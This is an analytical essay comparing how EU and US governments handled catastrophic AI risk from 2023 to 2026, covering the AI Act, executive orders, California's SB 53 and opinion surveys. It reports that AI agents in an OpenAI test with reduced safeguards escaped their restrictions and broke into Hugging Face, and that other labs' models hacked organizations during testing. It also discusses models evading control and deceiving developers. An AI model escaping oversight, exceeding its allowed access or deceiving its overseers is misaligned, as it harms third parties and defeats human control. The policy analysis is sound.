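Critics of the Omnibus call it deregulation. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, accused the Commission of joining the technology industry to weaken digital rules (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*). The charge is fair for high-risk uses, whose rules now start 12 or 16 months late, but not for the duties on catastrophic risk, which began on schedule.

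Regulatory tradition does not easily explain the difference, because the postponed rules are the ones that most resemble older European product law. A likely reason is that thousands of European businesses would bear the cost of the rules on high-risk uses, while the rules on systemic risk affect a small number of developers, most of them foreign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order safeguards, take a model off the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The developers' duties were already binding before then, but the Commission could not enforce them.

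In July 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 employees, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists, and Uuk expected it to grow to just over 140. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. The office has also hired outside evaluators such as METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Digi24, a Romanian outlet relaying a report by Politico. The office can carry out real inspections, but it is small for a body supervising some of the world's richest companies.

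The steps reported in the first months were modest. In November the Commission criticized Estonia for being late in setting up its national supervision under the Act, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Liisa Pakosta, the Estonian minister responsible, blamed the delay partly on the EU's own amendments and said a central European authority should do the supervising. One such authority, the AI Office, already supervises frontier models, so Estonia's delay mainly affects other uses of AI.

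Europe therefore fits the first prediction on paper, since its law includes binding duties and the power to enforce them. How strict the law is in practice depends on what the Commission does when a company reports a serious risk but still wants to release the model.

### Official statements from 2023 to 2025

In her State of the Union speech in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Few heads of government had treated that risk so seriously in public. She also proposed an international panel of experts to advise governments on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

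By early 2025 the emphasis had moved to competitiveness. In February the Commission shelved the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (Mügge and Saari, 2025) also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the codes of practice would mostly "help and support" companies. The new American administration was attacking European rules, most visibly at the Paris AI summit, but Mügge and Saari also blame fatigue in Brussels and disagreement among European governments. They argue that the Commission dropped the directive more because it couldn't gather enough support than because it planned to deregulate.

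In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. Officials had previously expected this around 2050. In her State of the Union speech that year, she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. She used her forecast of faster progress mainly to argue for investment, though it could also have been a reason for greater alarm.

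Von der Leyen was president of the Commission throughout, and the treaty's commitment to precaution did not change. If tradition determined how officials speak about catastrophe, their statements should have varied less.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests with some of its usual safeguards reduced. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got around the restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customer data or its regular products, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Alarm*. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organizations during testing.

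On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at the company, put the chance of this above 10%. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing development enough for safety research to keep up. He proposed independent evaluators inside the leading companies, common industry standards and eventually coordination between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

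EU officials reacted calmly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU already had a legal framework for the risks of advanced models. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helps lead its monitoring of AI, said that the EU had legislated for exactly this scenario. According to Digi24, some officials saw Coxon's warning as a chance to show that Europe had understood the danger first. The Parliament put the extinction warnings on its agenda for 30 September, as part of a routine review of how the AI Act was being implemented.

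The officials were right that the law covers loss of control. They may have been calm because they trusted the law or because they thought the warnings were exaggerated, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. But the July attack exposed a weakness in the law's coverage. The Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so it is uncertain how far the Act could have prevented the attack, even if the Commission had already had its enforcement powers.

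### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2026

A week after Coxon's warning, von der Leyen returned to the dangers of advanced AI in her State of the Union speech of 16 September. She said new models would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that hostile countries would soon have them. She also warned about models that improve themselves, citing agents that had escaped their test environments. Like Amodei, she wanted to "pace the frontier", and she gave the industry's own warnings as a reason: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

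This was the clearest statement of concern by a senior European official since 2023. But most of her argument was about hacking, which is only partly a catastrophic risk, and she relied on what American chief executives had told her about self-improvement. If Europe had its own precautionary view of AI, she probably wouldn't have needed to rely on the companies it regulates. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

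Her proposals were much weaker than her warnings. She promised joint work on testing and early warning with Canada, Britain and other partners, and a meeting with the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* notes that she gave no date for the meeting. She proposed no new legal limit on self-improving models and didn't say whether the Commission would use its month-old powers to slow anyone down. Uuk, quoted in another article, asked what Europe would do if a developer couldn't show that its system would stay under meaningful human control.

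Earlier in her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) had called reviving the economy "our number one priority" and said that the Commission's simplification packages would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. She also argued that Europe could profit from the most advanced models without building them. That position makes it easier to support a slowdown, which would mainly burden American and Chinese companies.

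Five days later, at the United Nations, she joined the leaders of more than 20 countries in a statement that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had initiated. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

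The leaders of eight EU countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, were among the first to sign, along with those of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, which do not share a tradition of precaution with Europe. France and Britain were not on the original list (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The number of countries had passed 30 by early November, according to ERR News' *Estonian PM*.

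Matthias Spielkamp, who heads AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thought the statement was aimed at the wrong problem. He said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a global agreement would take years, while enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking could stop reckless behavior soon. His argument doesn't depend on whether extinction is likely. If existing powers can restrain the companies, a government that takes the danger seriously should use them before asking for new ones.

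### The Dublin summit

On 13 November 2026, the leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit discussion devoted to AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. They had invited two outside speakers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told them that AI might escape human control. He puts the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that Europe had the technology and talent to lead the AI race and now needed speed, money and coordination.

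As he arrived, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said there were much more important things to discuss, meaning the choice of an EU representative for peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Latvia borders Russia, which helps explain his priorities. Latvia's president had signed the call for control in September. The leaders soon turned to Ukraine. Antena 3, citing Politico, quotes a senior European official who admitted that they would not pretend to be experts in AI.

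Hinton made an impression on some of them. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, who hosted the meeting, concluded from it that safety had to begin at the design stage. Von der Leyen spoke of the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI" that Hinton had described. McCurry reports in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* that she also relayed a comparison with medicines, which companies must test intensively before anyone can use them. Adopting that model for AI would take the EU well beyond the current Act, since medicines need official approval.

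The summit produced no such decision. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and von der Leyen said that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted to maximize the opportunities and control the risks. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the preparatory note dealt at length with investment, dependence on foreign suppliers, disinformation and cybersecurity.

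Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction would normally justify a stronger response than an agenda item three months later. The leaders may not have believed the estimate, or they may have thought that Europe could do little about the risk alone. Antena 3 describes paralysis and resignation in European capitals, which fits the second explanation better. Either way, the summit gives little support to the prediction that European officials are especially worried about catastrophe.

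Three days after Dublin, the Commission's independent chief scientific advisers and ethics group took a firmer position, stating in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They recommended letting low-risk applications develop faster while demanding stronger testing and safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Their reasoning is precautionary because it treats irreversibility as a reason for extra care, but they advise the Commission and do not make its policy.

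### Divisions among European governments

Within days of Amodei's essay, a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that stopping AI development was not "a viable option for Europe", because digital sovereignty required more of it. Amodei had proposed slowing down, so the ministry was rejecting a stronger demand than he had made. The ministry said that it took the developers' warnings seriously. According to PYMNTS's *Germany Says Europe Can’t Afford to Slow AI Development* (2026), the spokesperson also said that AI able to escape a test environment and enter other systems would be "an entirely new threat scenario" that called for a new policy response. OpenAI's agents had done this two months earlier.

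A week later Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed the call for control. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want both more AI and better testing. But Germany did not react to the Hugging Face attack as it had to Fukushima. German researchers were more open to restrictions. Those who responded to Science Media Center Germany's *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026) favored regulation and evaluation, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

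France has the strongest commercial reason to resist a slowdown, because Mistral, widely considered Europe's leading model developer, is French. Mistral urged Europe to press ahead when the American executives called for restraint, as Arab News reports. After Dublin, President Emmanuel Macron wrote that Europe had "no time to lose" and should give its companies their first big contracts. Yet four days before the summit, his office had published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also calls for clear, predictable regulation and wide adoption of AI. As in 2023, France wants rules that Mistral can accept.

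Estonia and Finland tried to combine the two aims. In a letter before the summit, they argued that Europe could still compete at the frontier if it invested in computing power and capital. They also asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to test the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary had made a more detailed proposal in October, which included a network of national contact points for cases where developers lose control of their models and a team of security-cleared evaluators.

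Hungary's paper is one of the few proposals that treat loss of control as an emergency to plan for. It would help governments respond after a loss of control, whereas the Code is meant to make developers prevent one. Neither the letter nor the Hungarian paper would stop a company from building a more dangerous model.

These positions follow national interests more closely than a shared attitude to risk. Governments with a domestic developer to protect resist slowing AI development, while small digital states want access to the technology and help in an emergency. Some governments that now sign calls for mandatory testing opposed binding duties in 2023.

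The fourth prediction, that Europe's position survives changes of government, has had only a weak test. The duties on frontier models survived the 2024 European elections, the turn toward competitiveness and the Omnibus, which is some evidence that European law is hard to reverse once passed. But von der Leyen remained Commission president, and officials' stated concern still changed a good deal.

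### Britain's institute without a law

Britain took part in European regulation for almost half a century before it left the EU in 2020. Its leaders spoke about losing control of AI earlier than most. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The next month he hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up a state AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release.

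The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. The government has taken the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to build a specialized testing institute, whose work depends largely on companies' cooperation. Britain's legal requirements for frontier developers remain far less strict than the EU's.

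The AI Security Institute partly fits Jasanoff's description of the British preference for expert bodies that judge case by case. But the British authority that supervises fertility clinics, one of her examples, can refuse a license, and the institute has no power to withhold approval. A developer could deny the institute's testers access to a model without breaking any law on frontier AI, but could be fined for denying access to the EU's AI Office.

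## How American governments treat catastrophic AI risk

The United States put binding duties on frontier developers before Europe did. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained very large models, and by the end of January 2024 his administration was compelling them to report. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the EU's duties for such models began in August 2025. As of December 2026 no federal statute requires developers to guard against an AI catastrophe, but California has such a law, and New York and Illinois have passed their own.

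### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release any model. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold, and no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

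The order described how a model could threaten security by helping people make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore an official American concern in 2023. Two days after Biden signed, Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity. She then asked whether it was not existential for an older patient to lose his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Von der Leyen had quoted the extinction warning that September and Rishi Sunak had spoken about loss of control in October, so leaders on both sides of the Atlantic sounded much alike that autumn.

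In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. Linklaters (2026) interpret the repeal as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation. Trump could repeal the order with a signature, whereas changing the AI Act takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Some of the difference in how long the two sets of rules lasted is therefore due to their legal form rather than to different levels of concern about AI risk.

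### Paris, New Delhi and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to keep out competitors. At the next summit, in New Delhi a year later, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan gave Europeans similar advice. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

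These speeches fit the tradition explanation better than anything else in the American record. Vance barely discussed how likely a catastrophe was. He argued from the losses regulation would cause, as Max More and Adam Thierer had.

Most of the AI Action Plan of July 2025 concerned building data centers and removing regulations, but it also acknowledged that people understand little about how frontier models work, and it proposed research on controlling them. It gave a testing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute. In June, the department had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

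Some risks meet the "demonstrable" standard more easily than others. Testers can show that a model writes working malware, but it's much harder to show in advance that a model would escape human control. The Benzene ruling put a similar burden on OSHA, but the administration chose this standard itself. CAISI also depends on companies to submit their models voluntarily.

### The order of June 2026

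In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organizations. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), Mythos and a similar system from OpenAI changed the administration's approach and set officials worried about national security against those who opposed regulation.

Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", an idea von der Leyen later relayed from Hinton in Dublin. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order in late May, then canceled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had campaigned against the draft overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

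On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities serious enough for special treatment. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval, and it doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

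Before the order, the Commerce Department's CAISI already ran a voluntary program to test models before release, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) points out. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) understates CAISI's earlier work when it calls the order the administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. The order's main change was to bring in an intelligence agency and let its director choose the models.

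### September 2026

Trump at first dismissed Amodei's call to slow down, telling reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that he also called the insiders' warnings a "HOAX" and that his family business has invested heavily in AI.

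Trump's allies gave other reasons. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who feared that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, since they didn't need permission. He added that they had a selfish motive to do so, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

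Sacks's argument is close to the traditional American one, that companies should decide for themselves and the threat of lawsuits will keep them careful. This approach works for harms like a hacked bank but fails for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.

Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (He had just ordered the government to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

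- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses them independently.
- **A committee of independent board members** receives the reports and oversees repairs.

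The government does not appoint the auditor or set a common test. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, probably because the accord carried much less risk for it.

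In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter directs it to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. The charter also calls for an account of the harm that excessive regulation might do.

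Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls ready by the end of January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Officials' statements in September 2026 support the tradition explanation of their beliefs. Within a few days of each other, von der Leyen treated the warnings as a reason to slow down and Trump called the same warnings exaggerated. But their actions differed less than their words, since she proposed no new limit on developers and he soon endorsed outside audits.

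### Congress

Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk under Biden or Trump. Its most decisive vote on AI regulation went against the industry, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". In this respect the bill would be stricter than the EU's AI Act, because the European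 Commission can take a model off the market but has much less clear powers over models that a company is still developing or using only internally.

Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. These measures are stronger than any that a European government has proposed, but they reflect what their sponsors want and do not bind developers until they pass.

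Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

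### California's numerical definition

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

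- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are low for a catastrophe. An attack that seriously injures 60 people would qualify, as would a cyberattack that costs $2 billion and hurts nobody. Two unrelated attacks that killed 30 people each would not qualify, because neither passes the threshold alone. A slow loss of human control over the economy might never qualify, since it might not include a single incident that large.

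The table compares California's law with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk. Some of the European details come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Duty | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Reducing risk | assess and reduce systemic risks | publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it |
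| Before release | send a report to the AI Office; no approval needed | publish a report; no approval needed |
| Internal use | mostly outside the rules | send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Theft of the model | protect the model adequately | describe the protections in the plan, and follow it |
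| Testing by the authorities | the Commission can demand access | no such power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation |

Europe is stricter on most of these points, especially enforcement. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million, while California would have to prove 600 separate violations to collect as much. The Commission can also order safeguards, whereas California's attorney general has to sue. And because California lets each company write its own plan, a company may satisfy much of the law by following a weak one.

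California is stricter than Europe about models that a company uses only internally. This difference is important because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. California could also enforce its law from January 2026, seven months before the Commission could enforce the European duties. Europe did legislate more strictly, as predicted, but the prediction that it would act earlier is doubtful, because California could enforce its law first and Biden's order came even earlier.

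New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois went further than California by requiring independent audits.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Since the Senate rejected the moratorium, the White House has tried to restrain the states without a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could displace conflicting state laws.

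Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the argument by Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president or an agency cannot cancel state law without Congress. No court has settled the question yet. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, so the pressure had some effect. But that law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, and California's law on catastrophic risk remains in force.

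The FRONTIER Act originally blocked states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan instead proposed a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

Republicans disagree about state regulation of AI. The governors of Florida and Utah are pursuing state rules despite Trump's opposition. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His bill, which he plans to reintroduce in the coming session, would nevertheless require developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

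### Does a security threat make America precautionary?

After September 2001, the United States acted early and forcefully against uncertain terrorist threats. If Americans are precautionary about security in general, we would expect strict federal rules on AI that could help attackers, and perhaps weaker ones on AI that escapes control by itself. The table lists the hazards named in the main American measures.

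| Hazard | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI's instructions, 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Biological weapons | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chemical weapons | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | not named | no | partly, as unintended access to systems | yes |
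| Binding on developers | yes, until January 2025 | no | no | no | yes |

Trump's administration has paid more attention to security threats. It kept Biden's testing institute because of them, and a model's skill at hacking led it to sign an order that many of its allies opposed. On biology, the Action Plan recommended that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. That would put the burden on laboratories and DNA suppliers, not AI developers.

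This attention did not lead the federal government to impose requirements on AI companies, though. After the 2001 attacks, Congress took over airport screening within months, and passengers could not opt out. In 2026 the federal government asked AI companies to share their most dangerous models for up to 30 days, and it forbade its own officials from reading the order as a licensing requirement. If framing AI as a security threat had the same effect as it did with terrorism, Mythos should have led to at least mandatory testing.

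The American government does use coercion in some disputes about AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and the administration temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The Commerce Department also requires licenses for exports of the most powerful AI chips, a strict form of *ex ante* control aimed at China. But commercial interests won large exceptions even for sales to this rival country. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China.

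Under Trump, the federal government gave loss of control little attention until models had hacked real companies. The accord covers alignment, but its example is a model that enters computer systems it shouldn't. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" at its first meeting. The third study could become the administration's first serious look at loss of control, though "accountability" might also lead it to focus on who pays for damage.

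Federal officials seem most likely to worry about a model escaping control when the result looks like a cyberattack. They would give less attention to a model that deceived its developers without breaking into anything. California's law treats evading control as a danger in its own right, alongside weapons. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

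### How much the president explains

Biden's order created a binding federal duty, and Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office. This is the strongest evidence that presidents matter more than tradition, and it contradicts the prediction that each side's position survives changes of government, at least for the federal executive.

A defender of the tradition explanation could argue that Biden's order was the exception and Trump restored the usual American approach. The record partly supports this, since neither president proposed requiring developers to get approval, and Congress passed nothing on the subject while either was in office. But Europe doesn't require approval for frontier models either. And if every strict American measure counts as an exception, no evidence could count against the explanation. By December 2026 the exceptions would include Biden's order and the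 laws of three states.

A change of president doesn't explain every shift in policy either. Trump was in office when Vance, speaking in Paris, mocked worries about AI safety, and when the administration brought in the NSA to test models sixteen months later. The arrival of Mythos and OpenAI's similar system better explains that shift. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53. He had objected to parts of the first bill, and the second left out the first's most demanding requirements, so the bills' content probably mattered more than any change in how he saw the risk.

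Trump will still be able to veto a law on frontier models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. From January 2027 Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so unless Trump agrees to sign the law, its supporters will need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

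## What the American and European publics fear from AI

The tradition explanation predicts that Europeans fear AI more than Americans do. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly found the reverse. Americans were among the most uneasy people in the world about AI, and most European publics were calmer. But the prediction is about fear of extinction or loss of control, and these surveys mainly measured unease about AI in daily life.

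### Seeing more risk and disliking risk more

A person may turn down a gamble because they think a loss is likely, or because they won't accept even a small chance of one. In *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, a chapter of *The Reality of Precaution*, Weber and Ancker (2010) review research on which of these explains differences between nations. They conclude that nations differ mostly in how large they think a risk is, and much less in how much perceived risk they will accept for a given return.

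In the 1998 experiment that bears most directly on Europe, Weber and Christopher Hsee asked people in the United States, Germany, Poland and China how risky some financial investments were and how much they would pay for them. The Americans saw the most risk and offered the least money, while the Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most. The Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. The national differences in price disappeared once the researchers adjusted for perceived risk.

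This matters for the tradition explanation because a general dislike of risk would affect every danger, including AI, and would probably last for decades. Perceptions are more specific and change with events. Mad cow disease, for example, could make Europeans see more danger in food without changing how they see software. The review therefore gives little support to the idea that Europeans are generally averse to risk. The evidence is thin, however, because the 1998 study covered only financial risk and only two European countries, and Weber and Ancker say that nobody had explored the subject systematically.

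Weber and Hsee attributed their results to the help people can expect if they lose. Chinese investors could turn to their families, and Germans also had strong family ties and an extensive welfare state. In a later experiment, Chinese participants took more risk than Americans with money, but not when choosing a painkiller or a topic for a term paper, where relatives can't absorb the loss. By this logic, a welfare state might make Europeans less worried about losing a job to AI, but it can't reduce anyone's fear of extinction.

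Weber and Ancker also describe two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, that make a hazard frightening whatever its probability. Dread is strongest for sudden and catastrophic harms. Researchers have found the same two factors in many countries, including France, Hungary and Sweden. An AI catastrophe would have both qualities, so we would expect it to frighten people on both sides of the Atlantic once they thought about it. The theory doesn't predict which side it would frighten more.

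### Unease about AI in daily life

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and asked 5,023 Americans the same question in June. In March, a separate sample of 3,605 Americans answered the questions about trust.

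The table gives the percentages for the United States and the ten European countries. The last three columns show the share of people who had at least some trust in each authority to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | More concerned | More excited | Trust own country | Trust the EU | Trust the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 10 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 12 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
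| Greece | 47 | 10 | 22 | 38 | 37 |
| Britain | 39 | 13 | 57 | 56 | 37 |
| Spain | 39 | 19 | 55 | 61 | 34 |
| Poland | 37 | 15 | 53 | 44 | 37 |
| France | 35 | 15 | 47 | 47 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 16 | 68 | 68 | 35 |
| Hungary | 33 | 18 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Sweden | 31 | 22 | 55 | 54 | 25 |
| Germany | 29 | 17 | 70 | 71 | 33 |

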